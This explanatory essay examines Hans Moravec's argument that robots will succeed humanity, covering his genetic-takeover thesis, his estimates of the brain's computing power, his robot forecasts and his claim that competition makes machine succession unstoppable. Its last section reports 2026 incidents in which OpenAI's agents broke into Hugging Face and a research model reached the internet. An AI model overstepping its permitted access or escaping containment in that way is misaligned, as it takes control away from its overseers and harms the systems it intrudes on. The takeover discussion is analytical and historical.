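# Hans Moravec on robots as humanity's successors and on competition among machine minds

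## What did Moravec claim, and where did he claim it?

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. From the late 1970s onwards, he argued that intelligent machines would overtake human beings and inherit their place in the world, although the robots he was building had trouble crossing a room. He made the case at greatest length in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). "Mind children" is his name for the machines, which he saw as offspring that inherit our culture instead of our genes. Writers had long imagined machines supplanting humanity, mostly as a calamity, but Moravec thought the change probable, very hard to stop and on the whole welcome.

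### A career in mobile robots

Moravec built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*. In high school he won two science fair prizes, for an electronic turtle that followed light and for a tape-controlled robot hand. During his master's degree he built a small robot with whiskers and photoelectric eyes.

As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera, steered remotely by a large computer. According to the history *1960 – Stanford Cart*, an earlier program had let the Cart follow a white line, but only if the line was clean, evenly lit, unbroken and free of sharp bends. Between 1973 and 1980 Moravec developed stereo vision for the Cart, the first on any mobile robot by the same account, so that it could estimate where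 objects were and plan a path around them. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, Moravec (1980) described an outdoor run in which the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third. He put much of the blame on harsh light and on shadows that moved while the Cart crept forward.

According to Edge's *Hans Moravec*, he joined Carnegie Mellon in 1980 and directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory, which worked on using cameras, sonar and other sensors to give robots a three-dimensional sense of their surroundings. In 2003 he cofounded Seegrid, a maker of vision-guided industrial vehicles, and became its chief scientist.

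Moravec first used evolution as a guide to research. In *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover*, Moravec (1990) held that solving a moving machine's perception and control problems a few at a time was among the best routes to general artificial intelligence, by analogy with how natural intelligence arose. Animals could see and move long before any of them could reason, so roboticists should start with those abilities too. A person can accept this advice about the order in which to tackle problems without believing that robots will ever compete with anyone.

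### The texts

Moravec had made the whole argument ten years before *Mind Children*. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, written at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, Moravec (1978) warned that intelligent machines, however benevolent, threaten us because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". They would cost less to make and maintain than people and would need no air, warmth or shielding in space. He pictured solar-powered factories in the asteroids producing more robots and more factories, growing exponentially as long as they built machines faster than machines wore out. "Our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe," he wrote. People who would rather not stand aside could join the machines through "transmigration", now usually called uploading. A robot surgeon would replace the brain with a computer simulation, one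 small clump of neurons at a time, until the person's mind was running on a machine. The essay was published in 1982. In a companion piece from the same period, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec complained that a vast shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field of AI.

In September 1987 the computer scientist Chris Langton held the first workshop on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers and other man-made systems, at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Moravec gave a 44-minute talk there titled "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway". Larry Yaeger of Apple, who filmed the proceedings, described the talk in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987). He remembered that Moravec was nervous but funny as he opened on cultural evolution, with a joke that fell flat about symbiotic flint arrowheads, and that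 he then discussed some robot experiments and estimated when computers would reach human-level intelligence. The written version, Moravec's *Human Culture* (1989), fills 34 pages of the workshop volume, which Langton edited.

In *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, October 1988), Moravec announced a "postbiological" world in which humanity finds itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He condensed the book for magazine readers in *After Life* (1989), which is the most convenient short statement of the theory.

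Moravec described a more distant future in two essays of the early 1990s. One of them, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), imagines a time when machines have converted most of the inhabited universe into computers. Artificial intelligences and uploaded humans live there together and must support themselves, and the uploads do poorly because they are burdened with simulated bodies. Moravec gave the piece as a speech at a library-technology conference in Chicago, according to Elon University, which collects old predictions. *Extropy*, a magazine read by transhumanists (people who want to use technology to escape the limits of human biology), printed it in March 1993.

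Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), which grew out of his shorter essay *The Universal Robot* (1991), covers the nearer future. It begins with household robots that have the brainpower of a reptile, moves on to fully automated companies that support a retired human race, and ends with minds in space that redesign themselves at will.

In 1992 Moravec told a correspondent that Bantam would publish a sequel to *Mind Children*, to be called *The Age of Mind*, in about a year. Dike Blair, who read a draft, wrote in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that it was about four coming generations of robots and humanity's eventual retirement. Bantam then cancelled the book, as the reviewer Tom Easton recalled in *Moravec's Mind Age* (1997), and Easton heard that another publisher would take it. Oxford University Press published Moravec's second book, *Robot*, dated 1999.

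Moravec reused material freely between these texts. In *Robots* (1999), a summary of the new book in The Futurist, he marvels at the diversity of Earth's life and predicts that the postbiological world will be "astronomically" more diverse. Nearly the same sentence appears in *The Age of Robots*. The essays are therefore a fair guide to the book's argument, though he may have changed any given detail.

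### The genetic takeover

Moravec's claims rest on a thesis about inheritance, specifically what carries information from one generation to the next and what that carrier needs to keep going.

Moravec began his account in *After Life* with DNA. For about three billion years, he said, all the information evolution accumulated was genetic, and testing a new idea meant growing a new body. Then nervous systems that could learn appeared. An animal stores what it learns in the connections between its nerve cells, which can change within its lifetime, so one body can try many things. At first this knowledge died with the animal. Once animals could teach by example, and people by speech, it began to outlive them and became a second stream of inheritance. Foresight also let people reject a bad plan without living through it.

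Writing, printing and computers then moved much of the second stream out of human heads. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that we now depend on a fast-growing body of information held "in our nervous systems, libraries, and, most importantly, computers". He claimed that modern technical societies rediscover in years what biology took millions of years to find. For the first chapter of *Robot*, he set a picture of an African village beside one of Manhattan, and a stone axe beside a microprocessor. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, commented that the Manhattan kind of life had arrived "much too fast for our biology to have kept up".

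At this stage, culture still needs people to read its books and repair its computers. Moravec's last step removes that dependence. Sooner or later, he wrote, machines will know enough to manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". They need all three abilities. Without maintenance they would wear out, without reproduction their numbers would fall with every accident, and without self-improvement they would only preserve human culture as people left it. With all three, machines can pass culture from one generation to the next without people. At that point, Moravec wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete" and our DNA is "out of a job".

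This claim is about what culture would no longer need, and it leaves open what would happen to people. In *Mind Children* Moravec wrote of a human race "swept away", while in *The Age of Robots* he described humans living in comfortable retirement on Earth. The takeover would be equally complete in either case.

He took the term from A. G. Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist who also spoke at the 1987 workshop. In *Genetic Takeover* (1982), Cairns-Smith proposed that the first organisms on Earth were clay crystals. A growing crystal can repeat its irregularities in each new layer, and when it breaks, the pieces keep growing in the same pattern. A pattern that happened to help the crystal grow or last would become common. On this theory, some clays helped form organic molecules that were useful to them, perhaps as a protective coating. Some of those molecules eventually became able to copy themselves.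 They stored information far more efficiently than clay, and in time life used them alone as its genetic material.

*Mind Children* opens with this idea, as the passages from other authors collected in Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* show. In both the clay theory and Moravec's account, the old carrier produces the new one because the new one is useful, the two work together for a long while, and then the new one turns out to be self-sufficient. *The Origin of Life*, an essay on the clay theory, points to the middle period, when a single organism holds more than one kind of heritable material. Human beings fit that description well, since genes build the brain and culture fills it. Cairns-Smith compared clay to the scaffold that builders put up to make an arch and then take away, and in Moravec's version humans have that role.

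The clay story is weak evidence, though. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in a passage that Tyler reproduces, concluded that nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay and that the search for a scaffold should turn to more conventional materials. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little experimental support for clay, but thought the general principle of genetic takeover was sound. Moravec could draw on Cairns-Smith for a picture of how one carrier might displace another, but he could not point to a confirmed case.

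The parallel also fails when it comes to bodies. In the clay theory, the new molecules take over from inside, and the resulting organisms descend directly from the old ones, whereas a robot has its own body, built in a factory. An essay on *takeover types* allows that a takeover diagram can represent either a mixture of materials within one organism or a whole ecosystem of organisms built on different materials. Moravec's robots look much more like the ecosystem case. In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler accepts the consequence and expects machine bodies to replace protein ones along with the genes. The word "children" therefore fits imperfectly, because robots would descend from us only through what we taught them.

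A third difficulty is that the only precedent Moravec cited counts against his claim about what would survive. In 1978 he assured readers that a machine civilisation would surely take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes. His precedent was Cairns-Smith's theory that crystals were early replicators. Richard Dawkins, discussing that theory in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), concluded that if such replicators existed, they "were utterly destroyed", since no trace of them remains in living things. Moravec's assurance has to rest on other grounds, such as the machines' interest in keeping what we value.

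Tyler credits Moravec with being the first to suggest that human culture would bring on a modern genetic takeover, but his priority is less clear than that. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins had already wondered whether a new takeover was beginning, with computers in the lead, that might leave DNA far behind. But Moravec had set out the substance of the idea in 1978, before he took the name for it from Cairns-Smith's book.

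### Two meanings of "evolution"

Natural selection, as biologists use the term, requires that the members of a population differ from one another, that they pass their differences on to offspring, and that these differences affect how well they survive or reproduce. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry applied much the same test to clay. Crystals plainly multiply, but the two asked whether crystals also have heredity and whether the hereditary variation affects their success.

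The peppered moths of industrial England met all three conditions. Some were pale and some dark, and the colour was inherited. Where soot had blackened the tree trunks, birds spotted pale moths more easily, so more of the dark ones lived to breed, and over some decades dark moths went from rare to the great majority. If the colour had come from soot staining the wings instead of from inheritance, birds could have eaten pale moths for a century and the next generation would still have hatched just as pale.

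People also say that cars or telephones evolve, meaning only that the designs keep improving. Moravec gave the example of the radio, which went from vacuum tubes to transistors within a few years while keeping the same circuit layout, the superheterodyne. Radios had no offspring; engineers made the change because they saw that transistors would be better. He contrasted this leap with the slow steps open to animals, which could never suddenly adopt iron skeletons. Tyler explains that culture differs from DNA in this way, because nothing in nature writes easily to DNA, while anyone can revise an idea and pass on the new version.

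Moravec used the word "evolution" in both the biologists' sense and a looser one, sometimes within a single paragraph. At the start of *After Life* he describes Darwinian evolution as a process of blind chance that discards its mistakes and copies its few successes, which is close to the biologists' sense. A few lines later he calls learning "a faster kind of evolution" and says that "machine evolution" has been under way since the industrial revolution. This is the looser sense, since no machine reproduced itself in that time. He ends the paragraph by predicting that culture will break free of its "limiting Darwinian roots".

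Four years later, in *The Age of Robots*, he seemed to take that back. Its self-redesigning minds plan their own improvements, yet "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". He argued that even a superintelligence sees the future dimly, especially when dealing with others more complex than itself. Some will guess wrong and perish, leaving those that guess right to found the next generations. He also described something close to a genetic mechanism, in which each mind would keep a "constitution", a core of general principles that it hardly ever changes while it rebuilds the rest of itself. The more effective constitutions would slowly become more numerous.

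The two statements are compatible if foresight produces the new designs and selection determines which of them last. But they give very different impressions of who is in charge, and Moravec never says how much of the outcome he attributes to foresight and how much to selection. Each time he writes "evolution", the reader has to work out whether he means breeding and dying or only progress. The difference matters because natural selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not anyone wanted it, while designers are at least aiming at something.

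Moravec expected competition to hasten the succession from humans to machines. On Earth, firms and nations that automated would outcompete those that held back. Machines would then expand into space, where people would be at a hopeless disadvantage, and in the far future digital minds would compete with one another for memory and computing time. He welcomed the outcome he expected. In 1978 he wrote that we are mortal as individuals and live on only through our children and our culture, so "shouldn't we rejoice to see that culture become as robust as possible?" Two decades later, in *Robot*, he still described intelligent machines as "children of our minds" that would learn our skills and share our goals and values.

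## How would robots come to match people, and by when?

Moravec advised starting with perception and movement, and he expected robots to develop in the same order, with abstract reasoning last. He dated each step by estimating the computing power needed to match a nervous system, then working out when a computer that powerful would be cheap enough to put in a robot.

### Why reasoning would come last

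Moravec recalled in *The Age of Robots* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers, doing the pure reasoning about as well and as fast as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Even the most successful programs needed hours to locate a handful of blocks on a tabletop and lift them, and many attempts came to nothing. Twenty years later, machines were still better at reasoning than at handling objects. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, as long as someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

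Tasks that people find intellectually demanding can take a computer very little computation, while things that any toddler does without thinking take an enormous amount. People now call this Moravec's paradox, although Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are efficiently organised for both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it, but nothing did it well enough to make that obvious until computers came along. Moravec gave the example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi to 707 places by hand and finished in 1873. Every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits.

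The brain has enough raw capacity to be good at arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) imagined a mad designer rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, which would let its owner calculate a million times faster than an early computer. But he estimated in 1991 that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

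Reasoning was therefore easier to mechanise, but Moravec thought it was of limited use by itself. Reasoning programs worked from small amounts of clean information prepared by people. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because nothing in it represented what a bicycle or a disease was. A robot that could see and kept a labelled model of its surroundings would supply this missing knowledge, and engineers could then add a reasoning program to it.

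Moravec thought that robots could develop intelligence as animals had, in small steps. This route "demands no great theories or insights", he wrote in 2000, because natural intelligence evolved through a chain of animals that could each survive. He matched robots to organisms along the way. The light-seeking "tortoises" that the psychologist William Grey Walter built around 1950 behaved like bacteria. The Stanford Cart of 1980, which took five hours to cover 30 metres, was about as fast and complex as a slug, and the 1,000-MIPS robots in Moravec's laboratory in 2000 had reached the level of a guppy.

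He also plotted the largest nervous systems in the fossil record against the memories of large computers. Computers grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so we seemed to be re-evolving mind "at ten million times the original speed". The chart gives a rate of growth at best, because it equates one bit of memory with one neuron, a match that Moravec admitted was arbitrary. Taken literally, that match would make a computer with 100 billion bits of memory, or about 12 gigabytes, equal to a human brain, and ordinary laptops have had that much for years.

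Moravec also argued that intelligence cannot be extraordinarily hard to produce, since evolution produced it more than once. The ancestors of octopuses split from ours before brains existed, yet *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* describes an octopus working out how to uncork a bowl with a lobster inside. This is good evidence about the animal stages of intelligence but much weaker evidence about the final, human stage because, as he acknowledged, no other species has developed a technological culture.

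### How much computing does a brain do?

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He joked that the field lacked a few theoretical breakthroughs, worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". But Moravec's experience with robot vision had persuaded him that the computers were hopelessly slow. He compared the situation to early aviation, where designing an aircraft around a feeble engine was heartbreaking work, but "with enough power anything will fly" and the refinements could come later.

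In the 1970s Moravec measured how far computers fell short of the brain in two ways. In the first, based on information theory, he defined a device's computing power as log₂*N* / *t* bits per second, where *N* is the number of equally likely states it can move to next and *t* is the time the move takes. He took the brain to have 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which makes 40 trillion bits per second. He put the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, at about 10 million bits per second. The ratio is 4 million, which he rounded to "about a million".

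Moravec based his other estimate on vision. He estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding all the edges in a picture of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times slower. He cut that factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so matching the whole brain would again take a million PDP-10s. At one million instructions per second each, they would perform a trillion instructions per second.

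For *Mind Children* he started again from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its wiring unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the later version of the calculation:

- The retina reports on a million patches of the image about ten times a second, picking out edges and motion. That makes 10 million detections a second.
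- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

In 1993 he had given the same figure for the retina but only ten trillion for the whole brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by those counts would give just one trillion for the brain.

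Moravec offered two checks on the higher figure. The first used IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent at chess to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency, and he could have fitted a brain estimate ten times higher or lower by choosing a different fraction. The second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio found in ordinary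 computers. The match is little more than a coincidence, since he assumed the figure of one byte per synapse.

In 2000 Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. His figure also covers only efficient programs that reproduce the combined results of groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. In another essay, *ripples and puddles*, he acknowledged that nobody knows how much computing power a program with humanlike intelligence would need.

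The uncertainty has a limited effect on his dates. If computers double in speed every year, a hundredfold error shifts the answer by less than seven years, and if they double every two years, by about thirteen. In 1998 he found that the doubling time had shortened from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and perhaps 12 months in the late 1990s. He reasoned that a humanlike machine would make economic sense only if it were cheaper than a human, so he estimated when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 and arrived at a date before 2030. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), also compared estimates of the brain's power with hardware trends and made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033.

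McCarthy was less impressed by the more exotic hardware. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, his notes on the book's manuscript, he complained that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers involved "wishful thinking" that Moravec had not sufficiently acknowledged.

The bigger assumption was that programs would improve as the hardware did. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." Sceptics could object that AI had made little progress in decades of rapidly improving computers. Moravec answered that AI researchers had not been using the faster machines. From 1960 to 1990 their funding shrank and their numbers grew, so they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones, and a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Chess was the exception. Computer companies lent their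 best machines for the publicity, and chess programs went from atrocious play to the world championship.

### Four generations of universal robot

The universal robot would be a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that runs different programs for different physical jobs, much as a personal computer does for information. Moravec divided its development into four generations. The table compares his 1993 plan, from *The Age of Robots*, with the plan in *Robots, After All* (Moravec 2003), which revised the dates. The last three dates in the 2003 column are the year of publication plus his "about 30", "about 40" and "50" years.

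| Generation | Decade (1993) | MIPS (1993) | Distinguishing ability | MIPS (2003) | Date (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, reptile-like | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | General-purpose perception, handling and movement | 10,000 | Perhaps 2020 |
| Second, mammal-like | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Learning from experience | 300,000 | About 2033 |
| Third, primate-like | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Modelling the world | 10,000,000 | About 2043 |
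| Fourth, human-like | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Reasoning | 300,000,000 | About 2053 |

Moravec explained the stages with a robot making beef Stroganoff. If a first-generation robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping, it will keep banging it until the owner moves it or the manufacturer supplies new software. A second-generation robot gradually learns to chop with the other hand. A third-generation robot rehearses repeatedly in a simulated kitchen and gets the job right on the first real attempt. The fourth generation adds language and reasoning. If told that water is running in the bathtub, such a robot would foresee a flood and go to turn off the tap. It could also accept a goal as broad as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

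The last 1993 figure, 3 million MIPS, does not fit the rest. It equals three trillion instructions a second, less than a third of the ten trillion that Moravec gives for the human brain in the same essay. Each earlier generation in the table has about thirty times the power of the one before, and another thirtyfold step would have given 30 million MIPS, three times the essay's figure for the brain. Moravec did not explain the shortfall, and by 2000 he had raised the fourth generation to 100 million MIPS, in line with his new estimate for the brain.

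The second generation of robots introduces something like selection. While a first-generation program is a fixed list of steps, a second-generation program offers several ways of doing each step, each with a weight that makes the robot more or less likely to choose it. In 1991 Moravec described "pain" programs, which detect trouble such as collisions and lower the weights of recent choices, and "pleasure" programs, which raise those weights when the batteries are full or a job has gone well. He later called these conditioning modules. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" or "bad", as one would a small mammal. If an entire application program kept producing bad results, the conditioning system might eventually suppress it.

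The conditioning modules would also need testing, because a robot would carry many of them and their interactions would be too complex to predict. Testing every candidate set in a real robot would be slow and might injure the testers, so the manufacturer would first run the candidates in a supercomputer simulation and discard the bad ones. The simulation would have to get everyday things right, such as whether a given grip will lift an object. Moravec proposed to build it from thousands of small models of how things behave, learned from the experience of working robots, because he did not think the computers of 2010 could work this out from basic physics.

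Each generation would do on board what factory supercomputers had done for the previous one. Third-generation robots would have their own simulators, and fourth-generation robots would use similar simulators to check their reasoning, dropping any inference that failed in a simulated case. Moravec modeled this on a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1959 to prove geometry theorems. Before trying to prove that two triangles were congruent, the program drew an example with random measurements and skipped the proof if the triangles did not match.

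In the 1970s Moravec wrote that cultural and biological evolution are "essentially the same" in that both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine the successes. The factory tests resemble biological evolution more than the robot's own learning does, because the manufacturer copies the winning modules into thousands of new machines. But the manufacturer also decides what counts as winning, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection.

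### The forecasts so far

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec predicted "truly smart machines by 2010". He reasoned that evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, the same time to get from worms to simple vertebrates, and the same again to get from those to us. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he expected the next step by 2010. The forecast failed by a wide margin. In 2004 Moravec wrote that the vehicles his company Seegrid was building had about the brainpower of a guppy.

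Moravec kept moving his predictions later. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary hardware in about ten years. By the end of the decade he thought that a supercomputer might have the power in about 20 years, given the sort of effort put into weapons laboratories. Over the 25 years from 1978 to 2003, he postponed his date for humanlike machines by about 43 years, from 2010 to about 2053.

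The universal robot is late on either schedule. According to the 1993 plan, the robots of 2026 should belong to the third generation, and even the 2003 plan had the first generation arriving around 2020. Companies sell humanoid robots, but a machine that does almost any simple chore has not become an ordinary household appliance. Moravec was more accurate with a narrower prediction in a separate timeline, *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, where he described a robot vacuum cleaner for 2010 that would map a home, plan its own routes, recharge itself and empty its own dustbag. Shops were selling such machines before the end of the 2010s. Roboticists also now routinely use some of the methods he assigned to the third generation, training robots in simulation and by having them imitate people.

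His hardware forecast has held up much better. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, at $1,999, with a peak speed of about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That speed matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, at twice the price he forecast and five years before his deadline. The comparison is generous to him, because the card reaches this speed only when it does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, whereas Moravec's MIPS figure is for a general-purpose computer.

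However, computers with enough power did not immediately become intelligent. In 1998 Moravec predicted that the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough for human-level intelligence within a decade, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed a quadrillion calculations a second, ten times his figure for the brain. Nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Moravec had expected such machines to be used for other work, and asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one "ersatz-human" when millions of real ones were available. In the 2020s companies spent far more than that on training single AI systems, because expensive training pays for itself if millions of people use the result. This is possible because, as Moravec pointed out in his own paper, robot learning, unlike animal learning, can pass from one machine to another, so each customer's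 copy of a program is "born" fully educated.

Machines gained abilities in an order that supports his paradox but not the route he expected. By 2026 AI systems could write software, hold long conversations and solve difficult problems in mathematics, while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Moravec had pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, and the last peaks to go under are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. But machines learned to converse, at least in writing, well before they could match human hand-eye coordination.

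But the systems that now reason and converse grew out of learning mostly from text, not out of robots. In 1993 Moravec allowed that a purely verbal system might know that an unattended bath will overflow if someone had given it a sentence saying so. He preferred a simulator, because a few general principles could replace "an indefinite number of sentences", and he did not foresee that the internet would supply those sentences.

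These systems also needed vastly more computing power than the reasoning programs of the 1960s. Reasoning took little computing power only in narrow subjects such as checkers and geometry. McCarthy disagreed, but Moravec was right that the computers of their day were much too slow for anything broader. In 1993 Moravec predicted that robots would match people in body as well as mind in the decade ending in 2040, which is still fourteen years away. Whether they do now depends mainly on the physical skills that he thought engineers would master first.

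## Why did he think the change could not be stopped?

Moravec missed his dates, but he had a separate argument that the machines would come eventually, whatever anyone wished. In the 1978 essay Moravec raised the obvious objection himself: "Wouldn't any sane human try to delay things as long as possible?" He answered that no country could afford to delay and that humanity as a whole would die of it. The reasoning takes him only a few paragraphs and has five premises:

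1. Intelligent machines compete for our ecological niche even if they are benevolent, because they can do what we do at lower cost.
2. Societies are subject to selection, as organisms are. Failing ones die out, and those that can keep up the fastest expansion eventually dominate.
3. Automation makes a society richer, which helps it to survive bad times and to expand in good ones.
4. A country that halts alone therefore loses to its rivals. If the United States gave up technological development, it would fall to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners.
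5. If all of humanity halted, some natural disaster would eventually destroy it.

Premises 1 to 4 are about rivalry. If they are true, a country cannot stop even if all its citizens want to. Premise 5 is about survival and would apply equally in a world with one government and no rivals. The two claims need different evidence. To judge the claim about rivalry, we need to know what happened to states that held back while others went ahead. To judge the claim about survival, we need to know how often disasters occur that could kill everyone, and how that danger compares with the danger from the machines.

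Moravec considered only two ways of stopping, by one country or by the whole human race, and in both cases he imagined people giving up technological progress in general. He didn't consider that rivals might agree to slow down one technology and carry on with the rest. Most proposals to restrain AI take this form, as did the computer scientist Bill Joy's call in 2000 to give up some lines of research.

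Something like premise 1 happened to farm horses. Tractors replaced them without any intent to harm them, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote on how the savings are used. Cheap machine labour might therefore make people richer instead of redundant, at least until firms run entirely by machines compete with the firms people own.

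### When does holding back cost a country its place?

The penalty for restraint depends on how much faster everyone else grows. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year while the other refuses some technology and grows by 2%, the faster one takes 71 years to become twice as large as the slower one. The slower country therefore has decades to reconsider. If machines raised growth to 30% a year in one country while the other stayed at 3%, the same gap would open in three years. Moravec expected something like the second case, because he thought large numbers of cheap machines would work as programmers and engineers and improve the next machines. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, premise 4 is much weaker.

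Distance matters too. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade and contact from the 1630s onwards, and the country stayed independent for more than two centuries while European ships and guns improved greatly. Then American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. Japan copied Western industry so quickly that it defeated Russia in 1905, so it did not "wither and die" as Moravec said failing social systems do. States, unlike organisms, can usually copy their rivals, and very few have disappeared through conquest since 1945. But Japan's policy of isolation did not survive, and neither did the government that had upheld it. Moravec predicted the same for American restraint, saying that the ideals behind it would end up mattering as little to the world as the opinions of a cult.

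Other countries have held back from a technology and lost nothing. In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, although Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had its own version. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service, and Boeing went on selling slower aircraft worldwide. The Soviet Union, which Moravec expected to profit from American restraint, fell far behind in computing and broke up in 1991. Economic weakness was only one of several causes of the breakup, but it fits premise 2 well. Premise 3 is true of only some technologies, and nobody can tell which ones from the general principle that societies compete.

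### What happened to agreements on other technologies

Biological weapons are close to a direct test of premise 4. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The United States did not succumb, even though its rival cheated as a pessimist would have predicted. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and lost little by giving up biological ones.

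The record on nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, inspections and American promises of protection helped. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and came to no harm. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Many Ukrainians regret the decision, although Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine might not have been able to use the weapons.

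Biologists also paused some of their research briefly, beginning in 1974, when a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Waiting did not threaten any laboratory's existence. The next year, biologists met at Asilomar, California, to work out precautions, and most of the experiments then went ahead under safety rules.

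Countries have been able to hold back from a technology when it added little to their strength, when inspectors or satellites could catch cheats, or when the pause was short. AI is a harder case because it has great commercial and military value, and because satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what the chips inside are computing.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Moravec would have predicted much the same behavior by applying premise 4 to a company.

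Yet companies did pause later that year. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September one of its research models got onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

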